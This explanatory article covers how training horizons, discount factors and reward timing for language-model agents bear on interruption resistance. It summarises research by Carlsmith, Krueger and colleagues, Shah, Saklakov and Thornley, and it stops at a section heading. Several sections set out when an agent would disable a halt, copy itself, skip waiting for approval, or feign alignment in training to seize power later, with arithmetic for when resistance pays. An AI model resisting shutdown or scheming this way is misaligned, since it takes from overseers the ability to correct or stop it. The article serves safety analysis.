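# Episode length, discounting and reward timing in training language-model agents

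## How language-model agents are trained, and what a horizon is

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or opening a web page. Software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, reads the model's text, carries out any command in it and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely and behaviour from low-scoring attempts less likely.

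Grading is harder when an agent may take eighty actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Developers have to decide how long a run may last, when reward arrives, how much a late reward counts toward an early action, and whether to grade a long job whole or in pieces. These decisions determine how far ahead training rewards the agent for looking. They may also affect whether the agent lets people stop it, which matters for safety.

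### One run of a coding agent

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe one such agent in detail in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that anyone can download, on 7,249 repair tasks from public Python projects. Each run starts with a prompt that lists the available tools and gives a bug report in ordinary language. The agent replies with some reasoning and exactly one command. The harness executes the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns the output or the error message. The agent's action and the environment's reply together make one *turn*. A turn can contain many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

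Before training, the team showed the model a short, six-turn demonstration so that it would pick up the format. The bug report concerns a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates a file (turn 1), pastes the script into it (turn 2) and runs it (turn 3). The output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent finds that a loop stops one divisor too early and edits that line (turn 4). It runs the script again and gets the right list (turn 5), then issues a submit command, which ends the run (turn 6).

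On the training tasks, a suite of tests then checks the agent's patch. One task comes from DeepChem, a software library for chemistry, where a function kept reporting a dataset's old size after the user had shrunk it. The project's own repair adds one line. The test builds a dataset of ten rows, removes one, and checks that the function reports nine. A run scores 1 if the agent's patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, minus a deduction for long runs. No turn before the end receives its own reward. A single score given at the end for whether the agent did the task is called an *outcome reward*. It gives little information about the run, but it helped raise the model's success rate on a standard set of repair tasks from 11 to 39 per cent. About nine points of that gain came earlier, when the team trained the model to imitate its own successful runs.

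A *trajectory* is the complete record of a run, including everything the agent wrote, every tool call and every reply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among actions, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one coding set-up that the survey cites, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

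### From a score to credit

The training algorithm has to convert the score at the end into an adjustment for every action that came before. It starts from the *return*, the total reward credited to an action, counted from that action onward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so all six turns of the prime-number run would have a return of 1 after a pass. With γ = 0.99, the first of the six turns would have a return of about 0.95, and the first turn of an eighty-turn run about 0.45. The effect of a given γ also depends on whether steps are counted in turns or tokens. *VETTA* (2026), a paper on assigning credit in multi-turn training, sets out both counts. At 0.99 per token, a reward a thousand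 tokens away shrinks to almost nothing. Golubev and colleagues include a discount factor in their formal description of the task but then add up the rewards without discounting, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1.

Training makes a behaviour more likely if its return is higher than expected, and less likely if its return is lower. The algorithm calculates this difference, called the *advantage*, by subtracting a baseline, the expected return, from the actual return. For example, if an agent always passes a task, another pass is no reason to change its behaviour. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

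Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets it by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each run against the others:

advantage of a run = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Golubev and colleagues, who use a variant of GRPO, sample ten runs per task. If three pass and seven fail, the mean score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, ignoring the length deduction. Each passing run then has an advantage of about +1.5, and each failing run about −0.65. The algorithm assigns each run's advantage to every token the agent wrote in that run. If all ten runs score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *WEAVE* (2026), a paper on training code agents, cites this waste as a reason to prefer finer-grained rewards.

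Implementations differ in whether they divide by the group's standard deviation. The agent training in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, only subtracts the group mean. The Cursor Research Team does the same in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial coding agent. The team explains that when every run in a group is equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones.

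Giving every token the same credit is crude because, as Zhang observes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The method still works because it averages over many runs. If reproducing a bug before editing the code helps, that habit will appear more often in passing runs than in failing ones, so training will reinforce it on balance. But the longer the run, the more noise the other actions add to each action's credit. Golubev and colleagues count this among the main unsolved problems of their approach.

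Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second model, the *critic*, which learns to predict the return from any point in a run. Write V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction at step t. The algorithm computes, for each step,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the amount by which the outlook improved over that step. Take some invented numbers for the prime-number run, with γ = 1. Before turn 4 the critic predicts a 0.5 chance of passing. After the agent repairs the loop the prediction rises to 0.9, so δ for turn 4 is +0.4. Turn 5, which confirms the repair, moves the prediction to 0.95, and the pass itself brings it to 1. The edit earns most of the credit, and the confirming run earns a little.

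The advantage in PPO is a weighted sum of these improvements from the current step onward, with weights set by a parameter λ (lambda). At λ = 0, the edit's advantage is 0.4, the immediate improvement. At λ = 1, it is 0.5, the actual result minus the critic's earlier prediction. λ mostly controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic's predictions, rather than how far ahead the agent learns to plan. Even at λ = 0, the final score affects the advantages of early turns once the critic has learned to predict it.

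The choice between PPO and GRPO is not settled. In the side-by-side comparison in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), both sampled sixteen runs per task, but PPO also had to train a critic that began as a copy of the same base model. GRPO became popular partly because it needs no critic. Long agent tasks have revived interest in critics, because GRPO cannot train on a group of runs until the slowest one has finished. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic and one run per task. Their method solved 29.8 per cent of a set of coding tasks, against 27.0 per cent for an improved GRPO, and was used in training the large open model GLM-5.2. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that GRPO did better than a lightweight reproduction of that method on single-answer reasoning problems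 but worse on multi-turn agent tasks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, use neither groups nor a critic, and take the average score of the whole training batch as the baseline. All of these methods let a reward at the end of a run shape what the agent does at the start.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on agents use "horizon" for at least three things, and arguments about safety go wrong when they slide from one to another.

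One meaning of "horizon" is the length of the task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to complete it, regardless of which system attempts it. A related measure is how long the task would take a person. The length of an actual run is a poor guide to either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. In its running example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world.

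The *credit horizon* is a property of the training set-up: how far after an action its consequences can still affect the reward credited to that action. For the coding agent of Golubev and colleagues, it runs from any action to the final tests. If a patch passes the tests and then breaks the project's next release, the advantages don't change. The credit horizon can also extend well beyond what fits in the model's context at one time. When Composer 2 works on a long problem, it writes summaries of its progress and continues from them, and training gives the final reward to every token the model produced along the way. The reward for an early summary therefore depends on what happens long afterwards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a closely related term, the *incentivized episode*, for the span over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences.

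How far ahead the trained model's own aims extend, if it has aims in a meaningful sense, cannot be inferred from the settings of the training run. A model trained on eighty-turn coding tasks might end up aiming to pass the present tests, to leave the user with working code, or to keep the project healthy for years. These aims could all produce the same patches and scores on the training tasks, in which case the algorithm would not favor one over another.

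The three can differ in practice. A job that would take a person a week has a credit horizon of one turn if the developer grades every turn separately and passes no credit back to earlier turns. A model that has only received credit within short runs might still care about something far beyond them. How likely this is remains disputed, and much of the safety case for short horizons depends on the answer.

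### Persistence and resistance

*Task persistence* means continuing to work after setbacks. In the prime-number run, the agent saw wrong output and went on to find out why. Developers want persistence because almost any long task includes a failed command or a missing package, and an agent that quits at the first error is of little use. But they also want persistence to have limits. Golubev and colleagues note that an all-or-nothing score encourages their agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to have a solution. They would like it to recognise when to abstain.

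*Interruption resistance* means acting to avoid, delay or undo a pause, a correction or a shutdown. Suppose an agent reads a notice at turn 30 that an operator will halt it at turn 40. A persistent agent may use the ten turns to get as much done as it can, and then it stops. A resistant agent might disable the process that would halt it, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. Developers have strong reasons to prevent this, and more so the longer an agent works unwatched. People halt an agent because they gave it the wrong instructions or noticed damage that the agent has not, such as messages going to the wrong person.

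An outcome reward does not distinguish a halt from any other obstacle. If an operator stops a run at turn 40, it has no finished patch and scores 0, the same as a run that never found the bug. If training included such halts and the agent could evade them, the runs in which it did would score higher, and the algorithm would reinforce the evasion along with everything else in those runs. Many training set-ups include no such halts. Golubev and colleagues, for example, instruct the agent in its prompt not to ask the environment questions, because an automated system is on the other end. An agent trained without halts has had no direct training for or against resisting them, so what it does when a person first tries to stop it depends on how its other habits carry over to that situation.

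### Four choices and a question

Developers have four main ways to alter the credit horizon or the weight of what falls within it. They choose where a run ends. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for research agents also caps steps or time. Developers also choose whether reward arrives in one score at the end or turn by turn, and how steeply to discount later reward. Finally, they choose whether to split the task, for instance between a planner that breaks the work down and executors that each carry out a part, with a separate reward for each piece.

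Shortening the credit horizon could make an agent easier to interrupt, but it would also remove credit for ordinary good work that is only useful later. An agent that disables the halt at turn 30 gains nothing at that turn. It benefits only because it can then finish the patch at, say, turn 60, so training favors disabling the halt if it credits that action with the final score, but not if it counts only what happens in the same turn. Running the broken script at turn 3 of the prime-number task also earned nothing at that turn, so it would never receive credit under a one-turn horizon either.

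## What an episode is, and whether a model's aims stop where it ends

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call one run of an agent, from start to finish, an *episode*. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his 2023 report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith says the word covers two different things. He warns against assuming that an agent always starts again from nothing after each episode, which would let a developer set how far ahead training rewards it for looking just by deciding where each episode ends.

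An *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or a single repair task, that a developer calls an episode and rewards at its end. The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training punishes a model for ignoring consequences. Its length depends on which consequences of an action can still affect the updates to the model, not on what the developer calls an episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no update responds to anything that happens after 1 July.

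For Golubev and colleagues' coding agent, the two are probably the same. Each run has its own isolated copy of a project, so a change made in one run has no obvious way to help or harm the agent in another. The two can differ when one run changes the conditions of the next, for instance because the agent leaves files behind.

### One point today or ten tomorrow

The episode a developer defines can differ from the one training incentivizes. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 point for itself (defect) or give 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperate). The developer calls each day an episode. Over a hundred days, constant cooperation earns 990 points and constant defection earns 100. The incentivized episode is one day if training still teaches the agent to defect, and longer than the developer thinks if training teaches it to cooperate.

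The standard algorithms for training language-model agents can reinforce defection even though consistent cooperators end up with more reward. GRPO and PPO are *policy-gradient* methods, which raise or lower the probability of an action according to the reward credited to it. Suppose GRPO samples ten attempts at the same day, and yesterday's agent cooperated, so every attempt starts with 10 points. Three attempts defect and finish on 11, while the other seven cooperate and finish on 10. The mean is 10.3, so the defectors are 0.7 above it and the cooperators 0.3 below. If yesterday's agent had defected, the scores would be 1 and 0 and the mean 0.3, leaving the same gaps. The inherited points cancel, so GRPO reinforces defection in both cases.

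Carlsmith, who calls his own understanding of this point hazy, raises a doubt about algorithms that compare each result with an expectation. An agent that lands on a good day does better than it expected, so training might reinforce whatever policy got it there. On a good day the algorithm does reinforce whatever the agent happens to do, but the effect averages out. Let p be the agent's probability of cooperating and B the extra points it inherits. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a cooperative choice raises the log-odds of cooperating in proportion to B(1 − p), and a defection lowers them in proportion to Bp. Weighting each by how often it happens gives

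p × B(1 − p) − (1 − p) × Bp = 0

An agent that cooperates nine times in ten gets nine pushes toward cooperation for every push toward defection, but each push toward defection is nine times as large, so the two cancel out. The 1 point for defecting does not cancel, because the agent receives it only when it defects.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a version of this game on very simple agents. Each agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

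| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward at the current step and subtracts a full point at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent cannot see its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and set the discount factor to 0, so each action received credit only for the reward at its own step. This is a very pure form of myopic optimization, and the agents learned to defect, as the arithmetic predicts. The team wanted this result because it showed that a learner designed to ignore the future did ignore it.

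### When training reaches across the boundary

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added a second layer of selection, *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks them by their latest reward and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Every agent still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, but with large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

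This happens partly because the ranking covers a longer period than the updates inside each learner. If a learner cooperates just before the ranked step, it starts that step in a better position, scores higher and is more likely to survive. Selection therefore credits cooperation with a later effect that the REINFORCE updates leave out.

That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the ranking took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking also reflects a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it probably started from a good position. In a population of cooperators that all score 0, a learner that switches to defecting scores 1/2 and ranks first, so the procedure copies it. But if it defects again, its previous defection lowers its score to −1/2, below the cooperators. To separate the two explanations,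 the team replaced the ranking with another layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over a window of recent steps. Cooperation then appeared only if the window was longer than one step.

They used *Q-learning* to isolate the correlation. This algorithm estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Here the estimate was the average reward the agent had received after taking that action. The agent had a discount factor of 0, no second layer of selection, and a 10 per cent chance of exploring at random. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, typically in 80 to 90 per cent of moves.

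The averages mislead the agent because they mix the value of an action with the circumstances in which the agent usually takes it. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional exploratory defection follows a cooperative move and earns 1/2, so the estimate for defecting rises. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent starts defecting repeatedly. Each defection then follows another and earns −1/2, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. An average that low for defection means that more than half of the defections came straight after another one.

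Krueger and colleagues got cooperation only when they started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. Some of the cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, but the team does not claim to have proved it permanent. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that learners of this type can converge to a policy only if every action the policy chooses is optimal given that policy. Steady cooperation fails that condition because defection always earns more reward at the current step, which is a reason to expect the agents to keep wavering.

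Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage in the ranking. In most settings, swapping brought cooperation close to the level of the plain REINFORCE agents, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and a ranking at every step. With swapping, no Q-learning run was mostly cooperative. Swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks but also made the service's users and their interests change faster.

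The REINFORCE result is the more relevant starting point for language-model agents, since developers mostly train them with policy gradients. Developers also select among whole models and training methods, keeping those that perform best. Carlsmith counts this as an outer layer of selection too, but expects it to be much weaker than the gradient updates. Krueger and colleagues copied the best performers every few steps, which selects far more intensely than choosing among a handful of finished models.

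A developer can also draw the episode boundary in the wrong place without any outer layer. For example, someone who treated each token prediction as an episode when training a language model on text would draw the boundary too early. The model's internal processing at one token feeds into its predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts that processing to improve those predictions too, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token.

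Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay on AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, defines an episode more practically, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode can therefore be shorter or longer than a transcript. If a model does a job and then earns a separate reward for checking it for mistakes, the work and the checking are different episodes, even within one conversation. If work from several conversations determines a single score, all of that work belongs to one episode.

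### The gold coins

Suppose a developer has checked all this and established that the incentivized episode lasts ten minutes. That limits which consequences can affect training, but the trained model may still care about what happens after those ten minutes.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded in training for collecting as many gold coins as possible within a ten-minute window. The model might learn to aim for as many coins as possible either within that window or over all time. If it has no way to give up coins now for more coins later, both aims lead to the same behaviour and reward. The longer-term aim could survive even if it earned slightly less reward, because training does not remove every imperfection.

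This kind of ambiguity arose in a well-known experiment, although it concerned place and not time. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The coin was always there in training, so seeking it and running to the right both earned full reward. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

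The main reason to expect a model's aims to outlast the episode is that a time limit may be an addition to the aim it would naturally learn. Carlsmith considers a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural aim for it to learn, and that aim doesn't imply that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. He adds that a model may not measure time by the calendar. Training might teach it to finish within a hundred clicks or a certain number of tokens. In deployment, a hundred clicks might take an afternoon, or a month if the user keeps stepping away, so an aim limited in clicks can extend past the episode in calendar time.

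Carlsmith also describes how reflection could lead a model to long-term aims. A model could begin with a mix of habits that all favor collecting coins, and later, in working out what goal those habits imply, settle on collecting coins over all time. Reflection has led a few people to try to influence the future a trillion years ahead, although evolution never selected anyone for effects that distant. He does not put much weight on the comparison, since many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

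On the other hand, training doesn't directly push a model toward aims that extend beyond the episode, and it penalizes the model whenever such an aim lowers its reward. If a model has five minutes to work on a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, it scores badly. A model that does nothing so drastic may still waste effort on distant consequences. Developers can strengthen the pressure against such aims by offering the model fewer coins during the episode in exchange for more after it ends, then training it not to accept.

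This test works best early in training. Once a model understands that it is in training and what training does to it, a model with a long-term aim may turn down the offer to keep that aim intact, and so behave exactly like a model that cares only about the present episode. Carlsmith calls such a model a *schemer* if it plays along to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. It therefore matters a good deal whether a model acquires long-term aims before or after it understands its situation.

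### Longer episodes, and ratings that look ahead

If a model's aims can outlast a ten-minute episode, lengthening the episode does not obviously add much risk. Carlsmith considers training in which each action receives credit for its consequences over a month. One clear added danger is that a model that wants reward within the month has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would yield reward by then. But crediting a month of consequences puts no more direct pressure on the model to care about the next century than crediting five minutes of them.

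Carlsmith still thinks the longer episode makes aims beyond it somewhat more likely. A model trained on longer episodes will have had more practice reasoning about distant consequences, and will predict them better. If it then acquires an aim with no time limit, it will already have many of the skills needed to pursue it. More speculatively, it may spend more time thinking about things beyond the episode, and so be more likely to start caring about them. Carlsmith also suspects, though he says he can't justify it, that a model used to looking a month ahead is more likely to drop the time limit altogether than one used to looking five minutes ahead. The argument about skills is the strongest of these, but it bears more on how well a model could pursue a long-term aim than on how it would come to have one.

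Developers may also set out to create long-term aims on purpose. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the coming year. Training on year-long episodes would take too long, since each attempt would need a year before anyone could score it. The company could instead have people rate the model's behaviour after a day, according to how much profit they expect it to produce eventually. The credit horizon would then be about a day, yet the ratings would favor behaviour that appears to serve a much longer aim. (Some proposals for making agents safer also replace outcomes with an overseer's judgment of each step.)

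The model might respond by learning to please the raters. But if the raters are good at predicting profit and hard to manipulate, a model that tries to increase long-term profit could do just as well without spending effort on thinking about them. The company would then have given the model an aim that extends far beyond the episode, with a length that depends on how far ahead the raters look. Carlsmith thinks this carries its own risk. Raters working from a day's behaviour may be unable to tell a plan that makes the company profitable from one that also does serious harm along the way, though someone who saw the results three years later could. Ratings based on predictions may therefore give a model a long-term aim without determining which one.

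### Is the incentivized episode a sound idea?

The ratings case is a problem for Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode. He treats it as true "by definition" that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after that episode ends. A reader who commented on his post argues that a definition can't settle this. Events within the episode produce the updates, but we can't infer from this what the updates incentivize, so the reader suggests calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead.

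The reader's main example is a reward designed to produce concern for the distant future. A developer might reward whatever behaviour best indicates such concern or, with much better tools for reading a model's internal workings, reward the internal patterns that constitute it. All of the reward would arrive within the episode, yet it would be odd to say that training exerted no direct pressure toward the concern it was designed to produce. The reader expects milder versions to arise by accident whenever models that score well within the episode are also more likely to have aims beyond it. On this view, what matters is how reliably the two go together, just as a process that keeps a number small also keeps its square small, even if nobody measures the square.

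Carlsmith anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a longer-term aim can sometimes earn more reward than a shorter-term one, and that it is then more natural to speak of direct pressure toward the longer-term aim. He uses "incentivized episode" only for the span within which actual consequences can influence the updates, and sets aside influence that comes through predictions of later consequences. Defined this way, the term still describes something real. The objection also does not apply to the credit horizon, which concerns only how far actual consequences reach. But it does show that training can encourage concern for later consequences even when they cannot affect the reward, so a developer cannot rule this out by shortening the credit horizon.

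### Shah's default

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, nonetheless thinks short training spans are a reason for optimism. In an interview published in June 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he responded to the worry that developers will accidentally train models to deceive them and that such models will go on to seize power. Shah agrees that developers could fairly easily train models to deceive by accident, but he expects training trajectories to last "a week or a month at most", rather than a year.

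His default prediction is that a model trained this way will look for ways to get a high score within the span it was trained on, such as a week, and will cheat if cheating works. Taking over the world is a poor way to raise a score in that time. He thinks a model would need an aim with a significantly longer horizon for a takeover to be worthwhile. He allows that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones: "I don't think we have an argument that rules it out". He considers that outcome plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't expect it.

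The estimate of a week or a month was a forecast from an interview Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, before the release of the 2026 agents. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it weakens as training spans grow.

Shah and Carlsmith both accept that training over a week does not directly reward concern for the following year, and that a model might acquire such concern anyway. They differ over what to assume without evidence. Shah assumes that a model learns to pursue roughly what training rewarded, over roughly the same span. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the model learns the aim without the time limit. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement, because an agent whose whole policy is one probability cannot represent an aim that extends further than its training. Shah's assumption seems the better starting point for a model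 that has learned to chase the score itself, since a score comes with a deadline. It is less convincing for a model that has learned to care about working code or solving a problem, because neither has an obvious time limit.

The length of the training episode may also not determine what a model treats as its episode in deployment. Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeking model that is rewarded after building a single piece of software has little time to take control before it is rewarded. The same model would have far more scope to do so if it treated its entire deployment as one episode. Long-term aims could also arise after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that an unusually ambitious assignment might give one copy of a model such an aim, which could then spread to other copies through stored memories or shared working notes.

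Shah's argument is about aims large enough to motivate a takeover, but a much smaller aim can give a model reason to resist interruption. For example, a model that wants only a high score on Friday may still have a reason to avoid being halted on Wednesday.

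## Why a patient agent might resist interruption

A model that aims for a high score on Friday has a reason to avoid a halt on Wednesday if three premises hold: it values an outcome that would come after the halt, the halt would prevent that outcome, and avoiding the halt would sacrifice less than the outcome is worth to it. The goal of finishing a task is enough to create this reason, without any wish to survive or hostility to people.

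An agent's *patience* is how much it values later payoffs relative to earlier ones. It determines how much a later payoff is worth to the agent when it is halted. The discount factor γ that developers use in training can also serve as a simple measure of a trained agent's patience, although the time span of a model's aims may not match that of its training.

### What a halt and a wait cost

As a hypothetical example, suppose a payoff of 1 lies 20 turns past the point where an operator would halt the agent. Avoiding the halt is then worth γ²⁰. If the operator instead asks the agent to wait five turns for approval, the payoff arrives five turns later, so the agent loses a share 1 − γ⁵ of its remaining value.

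| γ | Value of avoiding the halt | Share lost by waiting | Amount lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 23% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 67% | 0.01 |

Discounting weakens an agent's motive to avoid being halted, but it also creates a motive to skip waiting for permission. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 would remove almost two thirds of the first motive, but the agent would then lose something whenever it stopped to ask. For a payoff 20 turns away, the agent loses the most by waiting when γ is about 0.96. Heavier discounting reduces that loss because the payoff is worth so little to begin with, but this doesn't help when the payoff is close. For a payoff five turns away, the agent loses 0.18 by waiting at γ = 0.95 and 0.22 at γ = 0.8.

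Unlike an agent that discounts gradually, an agent with a hard ten-turn horizon values every reward within ten turns in full and ignores later ones. If the payoff is 20 turns away, the agent gains nothing by avoiding a halt. If the payoff is three turns away, a five-turn wait doesn't reduce its value to the agent. If it is eight turns away, the same wait makes it worthless to the agent, because it would then arrive in 13 turns.

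Even at γ = 1, waiting can reduce an agent's reward if the developer penalizes delay in some other way. Golubev and colleagues deduct points for long runs. If idle turns counted toward the length, an agent that expected this deduction would expect to lose points by waiting.

What the agent loses by avoiding the halt matters as much as the future reward. Suppose the agent can disable the halt by spending one turn editing a file. At γ = 0.8, that delay leaves it with 80 per cent of the reward's current value, while the halt leaves it with nothing. The agent therefore does better by editing the file, even if the reward is worth only 0.01. Smooth discounting never reduces a future reward to zero, so it can remove the motive to resist only when resisting carries an immediate penalty larger than the reward's discounted value.

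Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how large that cost must be in a simple model. The agent earns a reward r at every step, and at every step people shut it down with probability p. It can instead spend one step, and pay a cost C, to remove the threat for good. Its two prospects are

value of accepting the risk = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

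value of removing it = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, accepting the risk is worth about 50r, while removing it is worth 99r − C. The agent would therefore give up as much as 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. That limit falls to about 2 steps' worth at γ = 0.95 and rises to about 900 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9 the agent would not act even if C were zero, because it would lose more reward in the step spent removing the risk than it would gain afterwards. Saklakov notes that a large enough penalty removes the motive at any γ below 1, but the penalty has to grow with the agent's patience. The model often overstates the appeal of resistance, since in it the attempt never fails and the agent's work never ends.

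### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that agents add up discounted rewards. Thornley proved three theorems about trained agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, and modeled these agents as if they had beliefs and preferences.

The First Theorem connects an agent's preferences to its actions. Suppose the chance of a button press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. Even a slight preference is enough, because manipulating the button has no downside for the agent in this setting.

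The theorem has six conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. It does not care about shifts of probability between prospects it finds equally good. Finally, it cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of what follows.

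The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about the button. It keeps transitivity and the condition about other available options, and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If such an agent finds a short run and a long run equally good, it also prefers anything better than the short run to the long one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and, between runs of the same length, always prefers the one with more facts. With zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most six pairs and has some preference about how long it runs in at least 30.

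The Third Theorem considers how patient the agent is and allows manipulation to reduce what the agent achieves at some timestep. It assumes completeness, transitivity and the condition about other available options. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two runs if it achieves the same amount at each timestep in both and shuts down at the same time. We can therefore write a run as a list, so that ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means achieving 6, then 2, then shutting down. The proof below leaves out any timesteps before, between and after the two that matter.

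1. A patient agent will give up some amount e now to gain k times as much later. It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. It will also turn down an extra e now if that costs it l times as much later, so it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.
2. By completeness, the agent either prefers running on, ⟨i, j⟩, to shutting down, ⟨i, shutdown⟩, or prefers shutting down, or is indifferent.
3. Suppose it prefers running on. It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By transitivity it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e now to avoid a later shutdown, provided that running on then brings j + ke.
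4. Suppose it prefers shutting down. The same reasoning shows that it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e now to bring a shutdown about.
5. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

A more patient agent will make the trade at smaller values of k and l, so it will sacrifice more now for the same later gain. An agent that discounts by γ at each turn will make the trade across 20 turns if k is greater than 1/γ²⁰, which is 1 at γ = 1, about 2.8 at γ = 0.95 and about 87 at γ = 0.8. For a later gain of 1, it will give up anything less than 1, 0.36 or 0.01, respectively. These limits are the table's values for avoiding the halt.

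In Thornley's example, an agent worth using should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts then. This takes little patience. An agent that halved the value of everything one step away would still make the trade, since half of 101 is 50.5, more than the 50 it gives up.

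An agent with no interest in manipulating the button must break at least one of the conditions. Thornley considers training impatient agents with time-discounted reward and calls the idea promising, but every degree of patience that makes an agent more useful also raises the price it will pay to influence the button. The approach works only if people can keep the actual cost of tampering above that price. (Thornley has also proposed giving up completeness, so that the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.)

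### Discount factors near 1 and keeping options open

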